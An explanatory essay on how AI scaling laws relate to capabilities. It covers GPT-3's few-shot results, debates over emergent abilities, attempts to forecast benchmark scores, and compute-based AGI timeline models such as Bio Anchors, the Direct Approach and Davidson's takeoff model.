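Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but the projection concerns what models can do. In 2022, GPT-3 was the main evidence connecting the two. OpenAI trained it as the largest of a series, which makes it more informative than a single model would be. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight had nearly the same design and were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of text, so they differed mainly in size. Training compute rose in proportion to size, from about 2 × 10²⁰ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The loss followed the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations.

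### GPT-3 as an experiment

At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead put each task into the prompt, without fine-tuning, in one of three ways. A zero-shot prompt held only an instruction, and a one-shot prompt added one worked example. A few-shot prompt held as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once, usually 10 to 100. The model's parameters didn't change during these tests, so any improvement from the examples came from having them in the prompt. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

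These are some of the few-shot scores, in per cent:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 7.0 | 22.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 16.3 | 40.4 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 26.5 | 63.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 32.1 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 51.6 | 79.1 |
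| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 57.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 86.4 |

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. Scores rose with each increase in model size, and the largest model beat the 68.0% scored by a fine-tuned system that could search for the answers. In LAMBADA, the model has to guess the last word of a passage, sometimes from a clue a paragraph earlier. GPT-3 beat the previous record on this test by 18 percentage points. Other researchers had recently cited small gains on it as a sign that making models orders of magnitude larger was not the way forward.

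In arithmetic, by contrast, the six smallest models could hardly add at all, while the largest was nearly always right on two-digit sums and usually right on three-digit ones. Part of the jump comes from the choice of model sizes, because the largest model is 13 times the size of the next, and every other step is less than threefold. But accuracy on two-digit addition also rose from 12% to 56% over an ordinary step, between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, since Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which also suggests that it was calculating.

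On some tasks, even the largest model, GPT-3, did no better than chance. It scored 49.4% on Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing would get 50%. Another test, ANLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The smaller models scored about 33%, the same as guessing, and GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40% on the test's three rounds. GPT-3 could also almost never restore a word spelled backwards (0.4%).

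### Why learning from the prompt was persuasive

GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token, yet the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts tended to grow with model size. In one clear example, Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. The smallest model succeeded 0.1% of the time with a hundred examples. Text like this is rare on the web, so GPT-3 probably picked up the task from the prompt, though Brown and colleagues couldn't be certain. They also left open whether a model given such examples learns something new or recognises a kind of task it has seen before.

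For people thinking about AGI, this mattered more than any single score. A model that can pick up a task from a few examples is no longer limited to the tasks it was trained for, and that is a large part of what "general" means. The ability also seemed to come from size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that it was mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-2 had also seen much less text, so the comparison among the eight models is cleaner, and it also suggests that size was the cause. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came "merely from scaling". Several expected much larger models to learn more advanced skills from a few examples.

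GPT-3 correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with 57% for the average applicant. Readers could tell its news articles of about 200 words from human ones only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 76% of the time for articles written by the smallest model.

GPT-3's performance was uneven, however. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests, it scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, although Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference to most scores. The experiment showed that one model could do many things moderately well without special training and that larger models did more of them, but it did not show which abilities the next model would have.

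### Why the loss does not name the ability

The size of a fall in loss gives little indication of which abilities will improve, or by how much. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that, with 300 billion training tokens, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.09 to 2.01, or by about 4%. Between GPT-3's models of those sizes, accuracy rose from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition and from 58% to 71% on TriviaQA, while the larger model still did no better than chance on WiC.

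Learning a new ability can barely change a model's average loss, because few tokens may depend on that ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is a digit that a model can predict only by doing a sum. A model that can't add gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so its loss on that token is 2.3 nats, while a model that adds perfectly has a loss of zero. Learning to add then lowers the average loss by 0.000023 nats. Chance differences between training runs are nearly 900 times larger.

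*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same criticism of averaging, and adds that with scale, scores on some tasks rise steadily while others level off or fall. It proposes training a network to forecast a model's scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the forecasts had a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves.

The comparison also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models that other researchers had trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a story, the two groups of models followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at a given loss. On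 CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which group appeared better.

The loss is still useful. Several studies that Lourie and colleagues cite found that models of different sizes tend to get similar scores when they reach the same loss on the same text. However, later training can make models with the same loss differ in ability. A lower loss is therefore a good sign that a model has improved at something, but it doesn't show which abilities improved.

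### Abilities that appear suddenly

In the same month that Kirk and Krueger reported the projection, Wei, Tay and colleagues, a group mostly from Google, collected cases like GPT-3's arithmetic in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against compute, the line stays near chance up to some scale and then climbs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some techniques also helped only larger models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem began to help only at about 10²³ FLOP.

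Wei and colleagues' best example of the benefits of scaling was the WiC test. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 failed it because the model reads text in only one direction, and had recommended trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design but used about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance, so more scale overcame what had looked like a flaw in the design. Wei and colleagues suggested that more scale might also lead to success on dozens of other tasks that the largest models still failed.

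But the scale at which an ability appears depends partly on how models are built and trained. One team found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped a 68-billion-parameter model with new tasks but made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them. Soon afterwards, another team got it to work in smaller models of a different type. Wei and colleagues also expected better data to lower such thresholds. A list of the compute at which abilities first appeared therefore partly reflects the methods of the time.

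Emergence supported the projection because some abilities that seemed far off might be only one larger model away. It also undermined the projection, because if small models give no sign of an ability, nobody can forecast when it will arrive. If the ability still didn't appear after another tenfold increase in scale, that wouldn't show whether it was close.

### The objection that the test creates the jump

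Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is ten tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent. A test that accepts only a perfect answer then gives an average score of *p*¹⁰, and a test that counts wrong tokens gives 10(1 − *p*):

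| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | Perfect answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as the model improves, while the share of perfect answers stays close to zero and then rises sharply. On a test with only 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score exactly zero, and the ability would seem absent.

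In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified appeared under just two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. That alone proves little, since those may be common ways to score a test. Schaeffer and colleagues found more direct evidence by giving two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to four models of the GPT-3 family and scoring the same answers in two ways. Scores jumped with model size under exact match, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens were wrong. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' exact-match scores were above chance.

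They found the same with LaMDA, a family of Google models. Its jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also produced "emergent abilities" in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

GPT-3's addition scores suggest that the scoring rule explains only part of the jump. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits. If a model gets each of three digits right independently, scores of 8.9%, 11.9% and 55.5% for fully correct answers correspond to 45%, 49% and 82% per digit. The score per digit therefore rose by only 4 points between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, then by 33 points with the next doubling. This calculation is rough because the digits in a sum are not independent and the models may treat several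 digits as one token.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later provided stronger evidence against a purely statistical explanation. They tested models on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, at many points during training, and measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score. All three improved sharply once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even though the last two give partial credit.

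*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found another source of jumps by training many models to add numbers, each from a different random starting point. The results fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that averaging such results over many runs can still give a gradual curve. If large models behave the same way, a company that trains only one model of each size may see a jump that is partly due to luck.

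By November 2026, researchers had largely settled on a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks during training. They still can't say in general which jumps in behaviour come from a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

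Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is encouraging for forecasting, because a smooth score measures small models' progress before they succeed at a task. It makes less difference to the people who use the models. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a user who needs a complete answer still experiences the jump. The jump is sharper for long answers. If each of 100 steps has to be right, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of complete success from 37% to 90%.

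### Attempts to predict task scores

The best-known forecast of an ability came from OpenAI while it was training GPT-4. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model has to write a short function in Python. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the formula

$$-\,\text{average of}\,\ln(\text{pass rate})=a\,C^{-b}$$

to smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average is over problems, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It had sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and it published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Four of the other five did almost as well, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

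A thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but OpenAI made it easier by leaving out the 15 hardest problems. It did so because nobody can estimate a pass rate for a small model that almost never succeeds, but those are the problems on which a new ability might appear. The report gives no numerical error for the forecasts and says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". One example was Hindsight Neglect, a test on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

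Lourie and colleagues looked at how often such regularities occur at all. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether the scores followed a simple curve:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here *y* is the score and *x* is a measure of loss on held-out text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The study made no forecasts for larger models, so the 39% is the share of tasks with well-behaved curves, not a measure of forecast error.

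They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On three of them, the groups' results followed quite different trends. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve for one group's models and a clean one for the other's. In another case, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity may therefore come from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques might overcome these problems.

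Five months later, a team at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted the score *Q* directly from compute:

$$-\ln Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that random guessing would score zero. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. If a given increase in compute halves the formula's right-hand side, a score of 6% rises to 25%, and further increases by the same factor raise it to 50%, 71% and 84%.

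They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

The team also tried the two-step method used in the projection, which predicts a loss and then predicts the score from that loss. Its errors were about three times as large, because a mistake in the first step carries over into the second. The two-step method often fitted the existing data better, so a good fit didn't guarantee a good forecast. Among models the team had already trained, the losses tracked the scores closely, so the larger errors don't show that loss and ability are unrelated.

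The largest run in this study used only about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. When fitting the curves, the team left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. Models trained only on web text stayed at chance on code and mathematics, however well they did on general questions. The curves describe models straight after pretraining, and post-training can change the scores a great deal. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists this among the reasons standard scaling laws are hard to apply to finished products.

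Scores on multiple-choice tests are also easier to predict than performance on open-ended work. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested models on problems that require a written solution. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and saved copies from different points in training. Each copy attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. The score was the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. They then set aside the result of the model trained with the most compute, 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted it from models trained with less.

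On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the minimum rose to about a thirtieth. With one attempt or a hundred, the error levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the score. If the true score were 10%, an error of that size would mean predicting 8% or 13%.

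A second formula used the probability that a model assigned to a correct written solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the team fitted it to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. But applying it to a model that doesn't exist yet requires predicting that probability first.

One of the fitted constants shows the risk of extrapolating the compute formula further. With a single attempt per problem, the formula includes a fixed term of about 2, which means that no amount of compute could raise the score on GSM8K above roughly 14%. OpenAI had already reported 92% for GPT-4. The comparison is not entirely fair, because GPT-4's training data included some GSM8K practice problems and its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Still, although the formula described its own family of models reasonably well, it greatly underestimated what language models in general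 could achieve.

### How far this supports the projection

Given these results, it is reasonable to expect a model with ten times the compute to do better on most existing tests, and researchers can predict the average score on some of them to within a few points. The Pythia study found predictions reliable up to roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. The GPT-4 forecast covered a thousandfold increase, but only by leaving out the hardest problems. Gwern's extrapolation from GPT-3 also covered a thousandfold increase, but people wanted to predict abilities that no model had yet shown.

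All of the score forecasts start from models that already succeed some of the time. Forecasters have no curve to extend for a task on which every existing model scores zero, as was the case for running a research project in 2022. A smoother scoring rule could help if researchers knew how to give partial credit, but that is much harder for a research project than for an arithmetic problem, where they can count the wrong digits.

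No one knew what loss a model would need to do the work of an engineer or a scientist as well as a person. Du and colleagues found their thresholds for exam questions by examining models that had already crossed them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has since paired levels of loss with abilities, but none of the studies above gives a loss at which a model could replace an engineer or a scientist. Forecasters who wanted to predict when AGI would arrive had to get their threshold from another source.

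## Turning compute trends into a date

Once a forecaster has a threshold, getting a date takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose that training an AGI needs *T* FLOP, that the largest training run so far used *C*₀, and that the largest runs grow by a factor of *g* every year. The number of years left is

$$t=\frac{\log(T/C_0)}{\log g}$$

Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, about the pace Epoch AI has measured, it takes 8.4 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁹ FLOP and 14.5 years to reach 10³³. Better methods shorten the wait because they let developers get the same result with less compute. If they make each FLOP three times as effective every year, effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 a year, and the waits fall to 4.9 and 8.4 years.

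If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, each extra factor of ten in the threshold delays the projected date by a year and a half. Plausible errors in the growth rate matter less. If compute grows by a factor of 5.5 a year instead, it reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in 7.4 years rather than 8.4. Forecasters can also estimate the growth rate from known training runs, but nobody has observed the threshold, and serious guesses about it differ by a factor of ten trillion.

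The formula can also be used to estimate how much compute will be available by a given date. The projected window ends in mid-2032, twelve years after GPT-3. By then, growth of 4.5 times a year would give training runs of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 10³⁷ FLOP of effective compute if methods also improve threefold each year. On these assumptions, the projection comes true if AGI needs no more than that and nothing interrupts the growth.

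### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to find *T* was Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) sets out her calculation.

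Cotra's estimate starts with the brain's computing speed, which she put at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, give or take several orders of magnitude. The compute needed for training also depends on what counts as the brain's "training". This is unclear, so Cotra used six different answers, which she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the operations a brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra thought the direct calculation was much too low and raised it, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The low figure also implied a substantial chance that the compute used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, should already have been enough for transformative AI. The evolution anchor counts the operations performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and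 that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm.

Three more anchors assume a neural network that does as much computation as the brain for the same amount of experience. Its training cost is then

$$T = (\text{FLOP per subjective second})\times(\text{horizon})\times(\text{number of data points})$$

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for a task like running a research project, where results come late. Cotra estimated the number of data points from the size of the network, using a scaling law based largely on Kaplan and colleagues' law. She had no way to measure the horizon, so she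 divided the possibilities into short (up to 1,000 subjective seconds), medium (up to a million, or 12 days) and long (up to a billion, or 32 years).

The sixth anchor assumes a long horizon and a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training then resembles evolution, which tests a small set of instructions over whole lifetimes.

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, the rates after 2025 make effective compute grow about 2.5 times a year. Applying the simple formula to her anchors gives these waits:

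| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Years after GPT-3 at 2.5× a year | Years after GPT-3 at 13.5× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 11 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 21 | 8 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 24 | 8 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 28 | 10 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 34 | 12 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 44 | 15 |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Cotra's own calculation was more elaborate than this table. She treated each anchor as a broad distribution and worked out, for each year, how much of the combined distribution lay below the amount of compute a project could afford. This gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The table's medium-horizon estimate is close to this, at 2048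 (28 years after 2020).

Bio Anchors implied a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, slightly below the roughly 20% implied by a survey of AI researchers summarised in Karnofsky's *Where AI forecasting stands today* (2021). For later dates it was less cautious than the survey, which implied a 50% chance only by about 2060. Anyone in 2022 who expected AGI within five to ten years was being much bolder than Bio Anchors, the best-known model of the day, though the model did treat it as possible, with about a 10% chance by 2031.

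### Would the anchors work for any date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the retina to estimate that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to be that fast by 2010 and predicted human-level AI at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

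Yudkowsky thought that Moravec had extrapolated the one quantity that was easy to graph. The date of AGI also depends on how fast people learn about intelligence and on how much compute an AGI needs at each level of knowledge, and he said that almost nothing was known about how much it needs. In the formula, a wrong *T* can make the date useless even if *C*₀ and *g* are exactly right. He was confident that a good enough design could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do things in parallel that a chip could do in sequence with fewer operations.

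He was also suspicious of the median forecast in Cotra's 2020 report. That median was 2050, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to build AGI by training a huge network with 2020 methods, without assuming it would be built that way. By then, somebody would plausibly have used that route or a cheaper one, so her date was a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky added that his own median was about 2060, and that several people who had read the same report had medians of 15 years or less. This answers the charge that the method always gives 30 years. But if careful readers can get both 15 and 40 years out of the model, it does not narrow the date very much.

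A soft upper bound holds only if the crude route works, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. He mostly suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of the brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which counts against his view, but not decisively, because developers also added a lot of reinforcement learning and so never tested the unchanged method he described.

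Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026. But it credits Yudkowsky with a different argument. He reasoned that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, people would find something better first, so AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median whether or not those methods worked. Alexander considers this conclusion basically right, even though the existing methods turned out to be fast.

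### Cotra's revision

In August 2022, two months after Kirk and Krueger described the projection, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036. She still thought it probably wouldn't arrive within five to ten years.

Her most important reason was a lower threshold for transformative AI. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most of AI research might be enough. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI that made their field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

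A lower threshold also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought that a transformative model might have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which could require very long training tasks. An AI that writes and tests machine-learning code might not need that ability, because its work would resemble its training data. She therefore gave explicit weight to a brain-sized language model with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her original short-horizon anchor had centred on 32 seconds, so the change cut the estimated training compute by a factor of about 32 for a network of the same size.

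She also found an error in *C*₀. A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. By the simple formula, with growth of 2.5 times a year, correcting this moves the projected date about two and a half years earlier.

The Chinchilla result moved Cotra's forecast later. She had assumed that the data needed would grow as *N*⁰·⁸, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in proportion to *N*. For a network as large as the brain, this meant considerably more training. Readers were puzzled that a way to train models with less compute should make her expect transformative AI later. It did so because she had fixed the size of the model. If AGI requires a certain number of parameters, the extra data increases the compute needed to train it. If it instead requires a certain loss, Chinchilla showed how to reach that loss with less compute, so AGI comes sooner.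 The same result could therefore move the Bio Anchors date in either direction, depending on what *T* stood for.

### Reading a threshold off the scaling law

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI without comparing it to the human brain. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from the Chinchilla formula for loss and estimates how low the loss must be before nobody can tell a model's writing from a person's.

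*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (Barnett, 2023) proposes that a model can reach human-level performance by coming close to the irreducible loss *E*, and that the scaling law can show how close. A model that reached *E* itself would predict human text perfectly, but under the formula this would take infinite compute.

Imagine a perfect judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model are to write any given text. If *E* is the true unpredictability of human writing, the loss above *E* is the average evidence, in nats, that each token of a human text gives this judge about who wrote it. To be 10-to-1 confident after starting from even odds, the judge needs ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The number of tokens required is therefore

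$$k=\frac{2.3}{L-E}$$

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best model trained with GPT-3's compute has a loss 0.18 nats above the floor, so the judge would need about 13 tokens to tell its writing from a human's. With a thousand times the compute, the judge would need about 45. A scientific paper might run to 10,000 tokens, and to pass as human over that length, a model would have to come within 0.00023 nats of the floor.

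Real judges notice much less than a perfect one. If a person needs ten times as much text to reach the same confidence, the model can be ten times further from the floor. This handicap has an enormous effect on the answer for a 10,000-token paper:

| How much more text a human judge needs | Training compute required |
| --- | --- |
| The same amount | 4 × 10³⁹ FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 10³⁴ FLOP |
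| 100 times as much | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

These figures are an illustration, not Epoch AI's estimates. They differ so much because the loss above the floor falls only as *C*⁻⁰·¹⁸, so a tenfold change in the judge's handicap changes the compute by a factor of about 400,000. The calculation also applies the formula very close to its floor, where nobody has tested it. With a handicap of ten, the model has to come within 0.0023 nats of a floor whose standard error is 0.03. The Direct Approach uses measured curves instead of comparisons with the brain, but *T* still depends heavily on the handicap, which someone has to guess.

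The method also assumes that an AI whose output is indistinguishable from a human's is as competent as that human, as *Now this is forecasting* spells out. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, since the text is the work. But a biology paper reports experiments that someone had to carry out, and a model could write a convincing paper without having discovered anything. If the judges check only the writing, a model could pass the test without the competence the method assumes. Barnett and Besiroglu specified a trained expert and a long stretch of work, which makes bluffing harder but does not rule it out.

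The answer is called an upper bound because imitation is harder than competence. A chess program can beat every grandmaster while playing moves that no grandmaster would choose. Similarly, an AI could do good research before it could pass for a human researcher. It might need much less compute than the Direct Approach gives, but it should not need more if the assumption about competence holds.

Barnett's essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) argued for a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. A reader objected that an upper bound is not a forecast, and Barnett replied in the essay's comments that he was not using the bound as his overall view. His own estimate was centred on 10³² FLOP with the methods of 2023, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. By the formula, one standard deviation moves the date by almost three years either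 way at a growth rate of 13.5 times a year, and by more than seven years at 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) concluded less precisely that current trends would likely lead to AI with dramatic effects on science and growth "within several decades".

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compared the assumptions in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model with those of forecasters in a large tournament on risks to humanity. Even with the tournament's figures for investment and algorithmic progress, the model projected transformative AI by 2070. The forecasters themselves gave that less than a 20% chance, so they must have disagreed with how the model converts compute into ability. *Timelines to Transformative AI* notes that both the Direct Approach and Bio Anchors assume the scaling hypothesis, so agreement between them isn't evidence for it.

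### When AI helps to build AI

In Bio Anchors, compute and algorithms improve at set rates until someone trains a transformative model. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) makes those rates depend on how much money and labour go into research, including labour by earlier AI systems. As AI becomes useful, investment rises and AI takes over research tasks, so *g* grows as the threshold comes closer.

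Davidson kept a high threshold, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less effective compute than AI able to perform all of them. If effective compute grew steadily by 13.5 times a year, crossing that gap would take three and a half years. He expected AI to shorten this time, because once it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be doing at least 20% of those in AI research. His conservative estimate was that this would speed up progress by about 1.3 times, rising to 1.8 times if AI had automated 40% of the research. In simulations, automation cut the time to cross the gap by a factor of about 2.5. The model's main scenario reached full automation of cognitive work around 2040.

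The speed-up is controversial because researchers may not be what limits AI research. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update argued that many recent advances had combined simple techniques with huge amounts of compute, so even without humans, "the computers still only go as fast as they go". Davidson accepted that the tasks AI couldn't yet do would hold back the rest, and his conservative figure is modest. People freed from a fifth of their work could do 1.25 times as much of what remained, if labour were the only constraint. The speed-up is more doubtful near full automation, where the model's acceleration is greatest and Davidson had no data.

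The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a simpler argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), based on counting orders of magnitude of effective compute. He judged GPT-2 about as capable as a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, about as capable as a clever high-school student, and estimated that 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude separated them. Compute and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so he expected another three to six by the end of 2027, plus further gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents. He argued that a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could take AI to the level of an expert researcher, and he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

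Aschenbrenner sets his threshold by comparing AI models to people of different ages. But the step from student to researcher may not take the same amount of compute as the step from preschooler to student, and AI may not gain abilities in the order people do. GPT-4 passed exams that most adults would fail, but made mistakes that a child wouldn't. His best reply was that people who had predicted deep learning would stall had been wrong. That is a good reason to expect the next model to be better, but it doesn't show how many orders of magnitude of compute remain before the threshold. His date is at the very start of the window that Kirk and Krueger described.

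### How the assumptions have fared

Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Neither allowed for developers lengthening their training runs. Cotra expected spending to slow after 2025, but there has been little time to test this.

Cotra's big mistake was her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI's estimate for recent years is about 3. Over ten years, those rates compound to factors of 16 and 59,000. She wrote that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and her main source was a study of image classifiers. In that study, a network from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, to match its accuracy, which is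 an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she expected slower progress on a task that nobody could optimise for directly. Alexander thinks she should have raised the figure instead, since AlexNet's task was easy and had few improvements left to find. Even the study's unadjusted figure would have been much too low.

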